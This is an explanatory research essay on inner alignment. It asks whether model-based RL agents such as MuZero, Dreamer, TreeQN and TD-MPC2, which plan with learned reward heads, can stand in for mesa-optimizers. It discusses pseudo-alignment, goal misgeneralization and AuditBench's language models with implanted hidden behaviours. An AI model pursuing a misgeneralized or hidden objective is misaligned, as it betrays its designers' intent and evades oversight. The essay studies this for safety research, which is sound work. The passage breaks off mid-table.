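# Planning agents with learned reward models as stand-ins for mesa-optimizers

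## Inner objectives, and why a planner written by engineers might help study them

A mesa-optimizer is a trained model, usually a neural network, that itself runs a search, comparing possible plans or outputs and picking the ones that score well on some objective. Training produces that objective along with the rest of the network, without anyone writing it down, and it may differ from the objective the engineers trained on. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term and described the risk that a network with a capable search and a slightly wrong objective could do well in training, then competently pursue the wrong thing once its surroundings change.

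Inner objectives are hard to study in ordinary networks because it is difficult to find a search inside one and harder still to find what the search aims at. Some researchers therefore turn to agents in which engineers wrote the planning or policy-improvement procedure and training supplied an estimate of reward or value. The most common designs are value iteration networks, which build a classical planning algorithm into the layers of a network; MuZero, which searches a tree of possible moves before each action; and Dreamer, which trains its policy on simulated experience from a learned model of the environment. The environment's own reward is code that anyone can run, so in principle a researcher can check the agent's estimate against it.

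### A maze with three squares

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error on a numerical signal. For example, an agent might move along a corridor of three squares, numbered 1 to 3 from the left, with a wall at the left end and a door at the right. The *state* is the square the agent stands on. The two *actions* are left and right, and a step into the wall leaves the agent where it was. After each action, the environment's code returns a number called the *environment reward*, which is 1 if the agent went through the door and 0 otherwise. Going through the door ends the episode. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

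Most steps in the corridor earn nothing, so the next reward alone is a poor guide. Reinforcement learning instead scores behaviour by its *discounted return*,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the next reward and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. The *value* of a state under a policy is the return to expect from starting there and following the policy. With γ = 0.9 and a policy of always going right, square 3 has a value of 1, square 2 of 0.9 and square 1 of 0.81.

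*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) uses a similar row of squares to show what the discount does. At γ = 0, only the last step through the door is worth anything, so on squares 1 and 2 the agent has no reason to prefer either direction. At γ = 1, every action on every square is worth 1 because the agent can always turn round and reach the door later, so it again has no reason to prefer either direction. At γ = 0.9, the shortest route has the highest value. On square 2, going right is worth 0.9 and going left is worth 0.729.

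Bellman's equation ties the best achievable value of a state, V\*(s), to the values of the states that can follow it:

V\*(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · E V\*(s′) ]

Here R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and E averages over possible next states when the outcome is random. *Value iteration* solves the equation by setting all values to zero and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. In the corridor, each application, or sweep, spreads the door's reward back by one square. The first sweep gives values of 0, 0 and 1, the second 0, 0.9 and 1, and the third 0.81, 0.9 and 1, after which the values stop changing.

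Value iteration requires the reward function and a map of which action leads where, and a learning agent usually starts with neither. *Model-free* methods don't need them. Q-learning, for instance, keeps a number Q(s, a) for each state and action, and after each step it moves that number towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. An agent can act on the finished table, but each entry combines the immediate reward with the value of everything that follows. With γ = 0.9, an entry of 0.9 for going right on square 2 could mean a reward of 0.9 now or a reward of 1 one step later.

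*Model-based* methods learn the missing pieces and then plan with them. Murphy gives the usual motive, which is that model-free methods may need a great many interactions with the environment. The *world model* is the trained part that predicts what follows from an action. It includes a *reward head*, which outputs the *learned reward*, the agent's internal estimate of the environment reward. The *planner* is the procedure that compares possible action sequences and chooses among them.

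### What training selects for, and what the network searches for

For Hubinger and colleagues, a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possibilities for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Good results are not enough. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle and runs no search; the person who designed it did the searching. (Researchers dispute the definition, and a forum post, *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, suggests that current networks would contain heuristics approximating parts of a search rather than a clean search algorithm.)

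Training is itself an optimizer, since it searches through possible network weights. The *base objective* is the criterion by which training selects or adjusts a network, and in reinforcement learning it is generally expected return. The *mesa-objective* is the criterion that the trained network uses in its own search. If that search is perfect, the relation between the two is:

θ\* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

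The first half describes training, which searches for the weights θ whose policy π_θ does best on the base objective. The second half describes the network, which uses those weights to find the policy that does best on the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective affects training only through the behaviour it produces. If two mesa-objectives lead to the same behaviour in training, they score equally on the base objective, and other pressures, such as a bias towards simpler networks, determine which one the network learns.

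Closing the gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective is the *inner alignment* problem. Outer alignment is the separate problem of matching the base objective to what the programmers intended. A mesa-optimizer is *pseudo-aligned* if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not reliably beyond it. The standard illustration, also from Hubinger and colleagues, is an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. The environment gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door, but a reward of 1 for reaching something red would have been the same in every training maze. In an environment with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to the doors or, just as reliably, to the red objects.

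In the three-square corridor, both rewards give values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 while the door is red. If the door is painted blue and the wall at the left end is replaced with a red crate that ends the episode when the agent reaches it, value iteration on the environment reward still gives 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and the agent walks right. The same algorithm run on "something red" gives 1, 0.9 and 0.81, and the agent walks left by the shortest route. Its planning is still correct. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) classes such cases as *goal misgeneralization*, in contrast to incompetence in new situations. The paper also points out that when an agent plans with a learned model and its learned reward is biased, better predictions of what actions lead to can make matters worse, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

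The objective an agent appears to optimize can differ from its mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues call this apparent objective the *behavioural objective*, and define it more formally as the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward function from behaviour) would recover. They imagine a cleaning robot whose search minimizes the total amount of stuff in existence, and whose world model wrongly treats the dirt it removes as destroyed. An observer would conclude that the robot's objective is a clean room, but that conclusion would hold only until the world model improved.

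In another of their examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. An agent that maximizes button presses and an agent that maximizes lamplight both press as often as they can, so we can't tell them apart by their behaviour in that environment. We could tell them apart by the reward signal, because if the environment rewards light, the reward arrives when the lamp turns on, ten seconds after the press.

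### No answer key

The obvious way to test a method for reading the objective out of a trained network is to run it on networks whose inner objectives are already known and count how often it gets them right. But for ordinary networks, nobody can say in advance whether a given network runs a search, which of its parts carry it out, or what it aims at. Hubinger and colleagues expected even the first question to be hard to answer, because networks are hard to interpret and there is no precise general definition of an optimizer.

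The best-studied case shows how much work is involved. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back, so a careless move can make a level unsolvable. DRC, a network design from 2019, plays it well after purely model-free training and solves more levels when given extra computation before its first move. This suggests planning, but Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that other mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. They trained simple linear classifiers on the network's internal activations to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. These classifiers did far better than ones that saw only the board. Altering the internal plans then changed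 what the agent did, which is much stronger evidence of planning than the behaviour alone.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels of a DRC network's memory by hand and found the plan in 59 of them, laid out as paths on the board. Wiping those 59 channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, against 10.5% for the other 37. The network extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and prunes those that hit obstacles. The paper presents the network as an existing mesa-optimizer with goal-directed behaviour, so it is no longer safe to say that no natural examples exist.

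Their evidence for the search is stronger than their evidence for the objective. They treat the strength of the path activations as a learned value function, largely because it spreads positive and negative information along a path and decides between rival paths, but they list several ways in which it does not behave like one. For example, the environment penalizes each step by 0.1, yet the activations do not reflect path length. The network still tends to take short paths because a short path connects to its target sooner and so wins. A preference one would expect to find in the objective therefore comes from how the search works. This finding rests on their interpretation of the circuit, and there is no independent record to check it against. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), an earlier study of the same kind of network, motivates this work by suggesting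 that knowing how networks plan and represent their objective could be key to detecting or correcting goal misgeneralization.

When researchers already know what a network has learned, they can tell when a method for detecting it fails. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and then trained a second classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The second classifier did no better than chance, which was clear only because the experimenters knew the right answer for every network. The paper takes this result as evidence against looking for goals in a network's parameters. That conclusion seems too strong, since these networks ran no search and raw weights are a crude input for such a classifier.

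Researchers have implanted hidden behaviours in language models so that they know what an audit should find. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models and scored an automated investigator on finding the behaviours. Its success depended heavily on the training method, and models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations. When researchers build specimens on purpose, a detection method may therefore do well on them because of how they were made.

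### Using a planner written in code

An agent with a hand-written planner gives researchers another way to check claims about an agent's objective. Ngo and colleagues use PlaNet, a model-based agent from 2018, as an example. Before each action, PlaNet proposes many action sequences over a fixed number of steps. Its world model predicts where each would lead, its reward head scores the predicted steps, and the planner adds up the scores and uses the totals to refine its proposals. Researchers can see from the code that PlaNet searches and which number it maximizes. They can run the reward head and the environment's code on the same situations and compare the rewards. They could also test a method for inferring objectives from behaviour or activations by comparing its results with the reward head. However, Ngo and colleagues count the learned reward as a goal only if it rests on robust representations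 of outcomes, and they say it is unclear which representations PlaNet learned.

The design first entered this discussion as a possible remedy. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that combining a powerful hard-coded optimizer with a model trained directly to predict the base objective would avoid some sources of pseudo-alignment, because training would then favour accurate predictions even where an inaccurate one happened to produce good behaviour. They added that the learned objective would still be underdetermined in situations unlike those met in training. Hubinger also proposed the comparison as an experiment in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019).

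This bears on mesa-optimizers only if the agent is a fair stand-in for one. Its reward head learns from the rewards themselves, which made the design attractive as a remedy but makes it a less faithful stand-in, because training shapes a natural mesa-objective only through the behaviour it leads to. In the lamp example, the reward head would have the ten-second delay in its training data, so it might never make the mistake that researchers want to study. The code also keeps the planner separate from the reward head, which leaves less room for part of the preference to lie in the search, as it did in the Sokoban network.

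Even if the planner is a fair stand-in, the numerical difference between its learned rewards and the true rewards may not be a meaningful comparison. If the reward head in the corridor gives 2 for the door instead of 1, it doubles the correct reward, but the agent still makes all the same choices. If it gives 1 for anything red, it is exactly right on all the training data but sends the agent to the crate. Some planners also add the output of a *value head*, a trained part that estimates the total discounted reward still to come, so their reward head holds only part of what the search maximizes.

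## How value iteration networks, MuZero and Dreamer are built

Each of these agents plans using a number that its designers call reward. Training adjusts a network's weights to lower an error measure, the *loss*. In Dreamer and the video-game version of MuZero, the loss compares this number with the environment reward. In a value iteration network, the loss depends only on the actions the network chooses, so its reward map can contain any numbers that lead to good choices.

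### A reward map that only the policy loss shapes

*Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) describes a network designed to find routes across unfamiliar maps. In the main experiment, the network takes a grid marking the obstacles and the goal, along with the agent's position, and outputs a probability for each of eight directions.

A small convolutional network first turns the grid into the reward map R̂, which holds one number per square. (A convolution slides a small block of weights, a *filter*, across an image and outputs a weighted sum at each position.) The planning part then imitates value iteration. *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021) writes one sweep in essentially this form:

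Q_a(s) = Σ_δ [ F_a(δ) · R̂(s + δ) + P_a(δ) · V(s + δ) ]

V(s) = max over a of Q_a(s)

Here δ runs over the square and its neighbours, and each of the planner's actions a has its own learned filters F_a and P_a. The weights in P_a stand for discounted transition probabilities, so there is no separate discount factor γ. The network repeats the sweep K times with the same filters. Tamar and colleagues raised K from 10 on an 8×8 grid to 36 on a 28×28 grid so that the goal could affect the value of every square.

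Finally, the network reads off the Q values at the agent's own square and passes them through one more learned layer, with weights W, to get action probabilities:

π(a | s) ∝ exp( W_a · Q(s) )

In the grid experiments, the planner had ten internal actions and the agent had eight real ones, so only the last layer connects the planner's actions to the agent's.

We can set the weights by hand for the three-square corridor, with the door drawn as a fourth square. R̂ is 1 at the door and 0 elsewhere. The filters for going right add the reward of the square to the right to 0.9 times its value, and the filters for going left do the same with the square to the left. After three sweeps, squares 1 to 3 have values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1.81. The first two are correct. The third should be 1, though the agent still walks right. The error arises because the same filters apply at every square, so the planner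 can't represent that the door ends the episode, and the value of square 3 includes a discounted reward for stepping back and going through the door again.

Obstacles raise the same difficulty. The filters are the same at every square, so they cannot represent a wall blocking a move. Tamar and colleagues found that the network still learned to plan good routes by shaping the reward, so a fact about movement becomes something like a penalty in the reward map. This workaround has a drawback, and *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* reports that the network often got trapped in local minima of its value function and stopped moving.

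For the main experiment, Tamar and colleagues generated 5,000 random maps with seven shortest routes on each, and trained the network to predict the next step of the route. The loss for one step is −log π(a\* | s), where a\* is the correct action. The correction reaches the reward map by the chain rule:

∂L/∂R̂ = ∂L/∂π · ∂π/∂Q · ∂Q/∂R̂

No environment reward appears anywhere in this expression, and the training data contain none.

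Suppose that the last layer in the corridor example passes the Q values on unchanged. After three sweeps, the values on square 2 are 0.9 for right and 0 for left. The network then goes right with probability 0.71, and the loss is 0.34. If the door's number rises from 1 to 2, the probability rises to 0.86 and the loss falls to 0.15. Training therefore pushes the number past the environment reward of 1, and the loss keeps falling as the number grows. Doubling the weights of the last layer would lower the loss just as much without changing the map.

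Tamar and colleagues also trained the network by reinforcement learning, with environment rewards of +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling into a hole and −0.01 for any other step. They used trust region policy optimization, which makes actions more probable if they led to better returns than expected. The environment reward now determines which actions training favours, but the correction still reaches the map only through the action probabilities. Tamar and colleagues warn that the planner's rewards are "not necessarily the true rewards", although the learned maps look sensible when plotted.

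The planner still works well. On unseen 28×28 maps, the imitation-trained network reached the goal 97% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the better of two ordinary convolutional networks. With reinforcement learning on 16×16 maps, the rates were 82.5% and 33.1%. This design is the closest of those covered here to how training would shape a natural mesa-objective.

### Adding observed rewards to the loss

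TreeQN also builds its planner into the network, but it replaces the map with a tree. Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017), in *TreeQN and ATreeC*, start by encoding the screen as a latent state z. For each action, a learned transition function then predicts the next latent state z′ and a reward head predicts the reward r̂. Repeating this for one to three levels covers every action sequence of that length. In its simplest form, the network works back from the ends of the branches with

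Q(z, a) = r̂(z, a) + γ · V(z′) at the last level

Q(z, a) = r̂(z, a) + γ · max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) at earlier levels

where V is the value head. In practice it uses a weighted average that favours the best branch instead of a strict maximum, so that training can correct the other branches too.

The main loss is the squared error of the final Q value, as in Q-learning. This loss alone fixes only the sum of immediate reward and later value, so Farquhar and colleagues added a second term, η Σ (r̂ − r)², which penalizes differences between the predicted and observed rewards along the sequence of actions taken. They tried different weights η on the Atari game Seaquest, and an intermediate weight gave the best scores. The main experiments used η = 1.

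The added term thus trains TreeQN's learned reward to match the observed reward, while the Q-learning loss trains it to take whatever value makes the total right, even if that value has to cancel out an error elsewhere in the tree. A similar term for the latent states did not help, so Farquhar and colleagues left it out of the main experiments. When they inspected the trees, they found that the agent often did not go on to take the actions on the branches it had scored highest.

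### MuZero searches before it moves

MuZero keeps the search outside the networks. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained it on three board games and 57 Atari games without giving its search the rules. It has three learned functions:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

MuZero's *representation function* h turns the observations so far into a latent state. The *dynamics function* g takes a latent state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state, so it contains the reward head. The *prediction function* f contains the policy network, which gives a probability for each action, and the value head. The latent state only has to support good predictions of reward, value and policy, a requirement related to value equivalence. The loss doesn't require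 it to match the environment's state or to hold enough information to redraw the screen.

Before each move, MuZero builds a tree of possible futures from the current latent state. It does so in *simulations*, 50 per move in Atari and 800 in board games. Each simulation walks down the existing tree, adds one new state at the end, and then updates the averages along the path. For every action a from every state s in the tree, the search stores a visit count N(s, a), an average return Q(s, a) and the policy network's probability P(s, a). On the way down, it takes the action with the highest score:

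score(a) = Q̄(s, a) + P(s, a) · √M / (1 + N(s, a)) · [ c₁ + log((M + c₂ + 1) / c₂) ]

M is the total number of visits to all actions from s. Q̄ is the average return, rescaled so that the lowest value in the tree is 0 and the highest is 1. With the paper's constants, c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19,652, the bracketed term stays close to 1.25 in searches of this size.

The second term is a bonus for actions that have a high probability under the policy network and that the search has seldom tried. For example, suppose the search has tried left six times and right three times from square 2 of the corridor, with rescaled averages of 0.7 and 0.9. The policy network gives left a probability of 0.8 and right 0.2. Left then scores 0.7 + 1.25 · 0.8 · 3/7 ≈ 1.13 and right scores 0.9 + 1.25 · 0.2 · 3/4 ≈ 1.09, so the next simulation goes left although right has the higher average. The bonus shrinks as visits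 add up. Still, MuZero chooses its actual move by visit counts, so a strong bias in the policy network can affect behaviour even when the reward and value heads are accurate.

Now suppose that a simulation goes right twice from square 2, with γ = 0.9. The reward head predicts 0.1 for the first step, where the true reward is 0, and 0.8 for the step through the door, where it is 1. The value head gives the new state at the end a value of 0.2, although nothing more can follow. The search works backwards:

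- The second step gets a return of 0.8 + 0.9 · 0.2 = 0.98.
- The first step gets a return of 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.98 = 0.982.

If the first step already had two visits with an average return of 0.6, its new average is (2 · 0.6 + 0.982) / 3 ≈ 0.727. The correct return for this path is 0.9. The rewards contribute 0.82, which is too low, and the value head contributes 0.162, which more than makes up for it. Someone who looked only at the reward head would conclude that the agent undervalues the path. (As printed, the MuZero update leaves each step's own reward out of its return. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, write the return with that reward included, and the arithmetic above follows them.)

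Rescaling Q also removes the effect of the overall scale of rewards and values. If the reward and value heads both doubled their outputs, Q̄ and every choice in the search would stay the same.

MuZero stores its games and trains on short stretches of them. It encodes the observations up to some moment, feeds the next five actual actions through g, and compares the predictions at each step with what happened:

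L = Σ_k [ l_r(u_{t+k}, rᵏ) + l_v(z_{t+k}, vᵏ) + l_p(π_{t+k}, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²

The three terms have different targets.

- The target for the reward head is u, the reward that the environment returned.
- The target for the value head is z. In Atari, this is the discounted sum of the next ten observed rewards plus the search's own value estimate for the state after them.
- The target for the policy network is π, the share of visits that each action received in the search.

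The last part of the loss is a general penalty on large weights.

MuZero's reward head learns from the environment reward, but only on action sequences that the agent carried out. The search also applies it to sequences that the agent never tried. The head's input is a latent state that the value and policy losses also shape, and Schrittwieser and colleagues trained all these parts together. In Atari, the head outputs probabilities over 601 bins on a compressed scale, so a researcher has to average the bins, weighted by probability, and undo the compression before comparing the prediction with a game score.

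### When the reward head is silent or predicts a sum

In Go, chess and shogi, the only score is the result, −1, 0 or +1 at the end of the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues leave out the reward loss for these games. The value head learns to predict the final result, without discounting, and is the only part that scores plans. The dynamics function still has a reward output, but it isn't trained toward any target, so comparing it with the result of a chess game wouldn't show what the agent is pursuing. That comparison requires the Atari version, or another environment that gives rewards along the way.

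Ye and colleagues changed the reward head in another way. Their agent, EfficientZero, builds on MuZero and learns Atari games from about two hours of play. One problem they found was that single rewards are hard to predict several steps ahead. In Pong, once the paddle is clearly going to miss the ball, anyone can see that the player will lose a point, but it is hard to say on exactly which step. EfficientZero therefore predicts the *value prefix*, which is the sum of the rewards from the start of the imagined path up to the current step:

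r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹r_{k−1}

An LSTM, a network with a memory, reads the predicted latent states one by one and updates the sum. The search resets this memory every five steps because the LSTM is trained only on paths of that length.

To test the change in isolation, Ye and colleagues trained both kinds of predictor on the same recorded Pong games. Predicting each reward separately gave a lower error on the training data, but predicting the sum gave a much lower error five steps ahead on held-out data. Without the value prefix, the agent's mean score across 26 games fell from 1.94 to 1.48, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance.

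The change makes the learned reward harder to read. A researcher has to recover the reward for one step by subtracting one predicted sum from the next, which combines the errors of both. Suppose the actual rewards are 0, 0, −1 and 0, and the predicted sums are 0, −0.3, −0.8 and −1 (ignoring the discount). The implied rewards are then 0, −0.3, −0.5 and −0.2. Three of the four are wrong, but the total is right, and the search uses the total. Comparing predicted sums with actual sums over the same steps is therefore fairer. The predicted sum also depends on the LSTM's memory of the path, so the same state and action can have different implied rewards on different paths. EfficientZero also clips the game's rewards before training, so even a perfect prediction can differ from the points on the screen.

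Another change, EfficientZero's *consistency loss*, makes the latent states easier to interpret. It pulls each predicted latent state towards the encoding of the actual next screen. Without it, the mean score fell to 0.88. Ye and colleagues also trained a decoder to redraw the screen from latent states. It could mostly do so from predicted states, but only if the agent had trained with the consistency loss. A later version, *EfficientZero V2* (2024), keeps the tree search and raises the mean score to 2.43 with fewer simulations per move.

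### Dreamer trains its policy in imagination

Dreamer uses its world model mainly as a practice ground. In DreamerV3, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, applied a single configuration to more than 150 tasks. An encoder turns each observation into a vector z_t, and a recurrent network keeps a memory h_t of what happened earlier. Together they form the latent state. Several parts of the world model learn to match recorded experience:

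- The dynamics predictor guesses z_t from the memory alone, and its target is the encoding of the observation that actually arrived.
- The reward head predicts the observed environment reward.
- The continuation head predicts whether the episode goes on (1) or ends (0).
- The decoder reconstructs the observation, which forces the latent state to hold far more detail than MuZero's loss requires.

Once the dynamics predictor works, the model can run without any observations. Imagination training starts from a latent state in recorded experience. The policy network, which Dreamer's designers call the actor, picks an action, the world model predicts the next latent state, and so on up to a horizon of 16. The reward head labels each imagined step with a reward r_t, the continuation head with c_t, and the value head, or critic, with a value v_t. Dreamer combines them into the *λ-return*, working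 backwards from R_T = v_T:

R_t = r_t + γ · c_t · [ (1 − λ) · v_t + λ · R_{t+1} ]

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate depends on imagined rewards further along the path rather than on the critic's immediate prediction.

The continuation head can change what the agent pursues even if the learned reward is perfect. When the imagined agent in the corridor goes through the door, the reward is 1 and c should be 0, which gives a return of 1. If c is mistakenly 1 and the critic predicts another reward of 1 afterwards, the return at γ = 0.9 is 1.9. In a game with no penalty for dying, the reward head correctly predicts 0 for the fatal step, and the agent avoids death only because the continuation head cuts off the rewards that would have followed.

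The critic also matters a great deal because DreamerV3 uses γ = 0.997. If an environment gave a reward of 1 on every step forever, the first 16 steps would account for only about 5% of the discounted return, and the critic would have to estimate the rest. Its main target is the λ-return from imagined trajectories, so its estimates mostly reflect the learned reward. However, DreamerV3 also trains the critic on recorded trajectories with the observed rewards, at a weight of 0.3, to help in environments where rewards are hard to predict. Some information about the environment reward therefore reaches the policy without passing through the reward head.

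The actor's loss for an imagined step is

−A_t · log π(a_t | s_t), where A_t = (R_t − v_t) / max(1, S)

An action becomes more probable if its return was higher than the critic predicted, and less probable if it was lower. S measures the spread of recent returns, and once it exceeds 1, the overall size of the returns no longer affects the update. A small bonus for randomness keeps the actor exploring. This gradient updates only the actor, which has no direct access to the environment reward.

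When DreamerV3 acts in the environment, it samples an action from the actor and does no lookahead. The actor is therefore another learned component between the learned reward and behaviour. Reversing the sign of the reward head after training would not change the agent's behaviour, because the head is no longer used. The same change in Atari MuZero could affect the next move. Dreamer's behaviour can fail to match the environment reward because the learned reward is wrong, or because the actor learned to maximize a correct learned reward only in the situations imagined during training.

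### Dreamer 4 learns its rewards from recordings

DreamerV3 trains while it interacts with the environment, so it can correct some of its mistakes. If the actor learns to seek out something that the reward head overrates, it will probably try it, and the lower actual reward then enters the training data. Dreamer 4 can't correct its mistakes this way, because Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play, without any interaction with the game.

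Training has three phases. The world model first learns, without rewards, to predict video from past frames and actions. The second phase adds a reward head and a policy network, both of which receive a code for one of 20 tasks. The policy network learns to imitate the human players. The reward head learns to predict success labels, which the researchers derived by applying a rule to the game's event log rather than from a reward returned by Minecraft. The rule is still exact enough to check the head against. Half of the sequences in this phase were selected because a player completes one of the tasks in them, so the head sees success far more often than it would in ordinary play.

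In the last phase, the policy trains on imagined trajectories while a value head learns to predict λ-returns. The rest of the world model stays frozen, so the policy optimizes against a fixed learned reward. Two features of the policy loss weaken the link between that reward and behaviour. The loss uses only the sign of R_t − v_t, so it ignores how much better or worse an action turned out. It also penalizes the policy for moving away from a frozen copy of the imitation policy. Hafner and colleagues added this penalty to keep the policy's behaviour reasonable. As a result, some of Dreamer 4's behaviour comes from the human players rather than the reward head.

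Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long test episodes and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. It was the first agent to obtain a diamond after learning only from recordings. Imagination training helped most on the harder items. The learned reward therefore influences behaviour, but someone who saw Dreamer 4 chop a tree could not tell from the design alone whether the reward head or the imitation policy was responsible.

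### TD-MPC2 plans at every step

TD-MPC2 has much the same learned parts as Dreamer but plans each time it acts. It controls simulated robots and bodies, where an action is a list of continuous quantities such as joint forces, so it can't build a tree with one branch per action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes it as one of the strongest model-based agents for continuous control as of the mid-2020s.

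Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, give it an encoder, a latent dynamics function, a reward head, a value head and a policy network. There is no decoder. The dynamics function learns to predict the encoding of the next observation, and the reward head learns to predict the observed reward. The target for the value head is

q_t = r_t + γ · Q̄(z_{t+1}, p(z_{t+1}))

where r_t is the observed reward, p is the policy network and Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the value head. The policy network learns to choose actions that the value head rates highly, with a bonus for randomness.

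To act, TD-MPC2 samples and refines action sequences much as PlaNet does, but the policy network supplies some of the proposals and the value head adds to the score. With a horizon of H steps, a sequence scores

r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r̂_{H−1} + γᴴQ(z_H, a_H)

The agent takes only the first action, then plans again at the next step, starting from the previous solution. Changing the reward head can therefore change its behaviour immediately, as in Atari MuZero.

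The last term of the score comes from the value head, which learns from observed rewards rather than from the reward head's predictions. The two heads estimate related quantities separately, so they can disagree. For instance, if the reward head overrated an event that the value head rated correctly, the planner would overvalue the event when it fell within the next H steps but not when it lay further off. Dreamer's critic is less likely to disagree with the reward head, because it learns mainly from that head's predictions.

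TD-MPC2 is also practical for researchers who want to study many agents. Hansen and colleagues tested it on 104 tasks with the same settings and released the code and more than 300 trained models. One of their agents performs 80 tasks with a single set of weights. Its reward head also takes a learned embedding of the task as input, so the agent has 80 learned rewards, and a researcher would need to compare each one with a different environment reward.

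The table below sets out the designs side by side. For DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4, "plans" means imagined trajectories.

| Agent | Where the planner is | When it runs | What supervises the learned reward | Which part scores plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration network | Inside the network, as repeated convolution and maximum | At every action | Only the policy loss | Reward map, through the values that the sweeps compute from it |
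| TreeQN | Inside the network, as a tree of fixed depth | At every action | Observed reward and the Q-learning loss | Reward head and value head |
| MuZero, Atari | In a tree search outside the networks | Before every action | Observed reward | Reward head and value head; the policy network influences which plans the search tries |
| MuZero, board games | In the same tree search | Before every action | Nothing | Value head |
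| EfficientZero | In the same kind of tree search | Before every action | Sums of observed, clipped rewards | Value prefix and value head |
| DreamerV3 | In imagination training; none when acting | During training only | Observed reward | Reward, continuation and value heads |
| Dreamer 4 | In imagination training; none when acting | During the last training phase only | Success labels from recorded events | Reward and value heads; a penalty keeps the policy close to imitation |
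| TD-MPC2 | In a sampling procedure outside the networks | Before every action | Observed reward | Reward head for the next H steps, value head beyond them |

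## The argument over whether these agents count as mesa-optimizers

Each of these agents has a hand-written procedure that favours plans or actions with high learned scores. Hubinger and colleagues considered such agents when they introduced the term "mesa-optimizer". Their first example of a neural network that is an optimizer is TreeQN, which they call an optimizer "by design" because engineers built its tree search. They then imagine an ordinary Q-learning network that learns a similar algorithm on its own.

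Whether an agent with built-in planning is a mesa-optimizer depends on how one reads the definitions. TreeQN is an optimizer because it searches internally for actions that score high on an explicit objective. Mesa-optimization occurs when training finds a model that is an optimizer. This is harder to apply to TreeQN, which performs a tree search with any weights, including the random ones it starts with. Training determines only the numbers in the tree.

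The paper describes the combination of a hard-coded search and a trained reward predictor as a mesa-optimizer, but one of its authors said in an online discussion of the paper that systems with hard-coded optimization are not mesa-optimizers.

### What a hand-written search leaves out

That author's reason was that a network can put a learned search to any use. For example, it might use the same circuits to plan and to make predictions. In MuZero, the code decides when the tree search runs, and the reward head can't call it. Hubinger and colleagues also worried that optimization might appear where nobody intended it, and an agent built with a planner can't show when that happens.

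A hand-written planner may also mislead researchers about what to look for. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* criticizes the expectation that a network would contain an "optimizer module" clearly distinct from the rest. MuZero does have such a module, so a detection method that relied on this separation could work on MuZero and fail on a network that had learned to search.

The best reply is that these points concern the origin and layout of the search, while the danger comes mostly from its objective. Vladimir Mikulik, one of the paper's authors, takes this view of the danger in *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019), where he reads "optimiser" as a metaphor for goal-directedness and worries about any system that competently pursues the wrong goal. If a hand-written planner and a learned one have the same objective, world model and competence, they will choose plans that score equally well on that objective,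 so it makes little difference to the outcome whether the search was learned.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of model-based agents, puts agents with hand-written planners in a separate category, "steered optimizers". In these, engineers write the algorithm that learns about the world, plans and acts, and reward signals steer it towards particular goals. Byrnes considers the inner alignment problem here directly analogous to the one for mesa-optimizers, but expects somewhat different failures and remedies. He also thinks future AI is at least comparably likely to take this form. If he is right, these agents are worth studying whether or not they resemble mesa-optimizers.

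### Accurate predictions and good behaviour

A more serious difference is how training shapes the objective. An ordinary mesa-objective only has to lead to good behaviour, whereas training corrects a reward head's wrong predictions even when they don't make the agent's behaviour worse. Hubinger and colleagues expected this correction to avoid some sources of pseudo-alignment.

The three-square corridor shows which ones. As before, the door is red in training. Afterwards it is blue, and a red crate that also ends the episode stands in place of the wall. Suppose that the learned reward is one of the following:

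- 1 for going through a door
- 1 for reaching something red
- −1 for every step until the episode ends

In training, a planner that maximizes any of these walks straight to the door.

| Learned reward | Route in training | Mean squared error on the walk from square 1 | First move from square 1 after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a door | Right to the door | 0 | Right, towards the door |
| 1 for something red | Right to the door | 0 | Left, to the crate |
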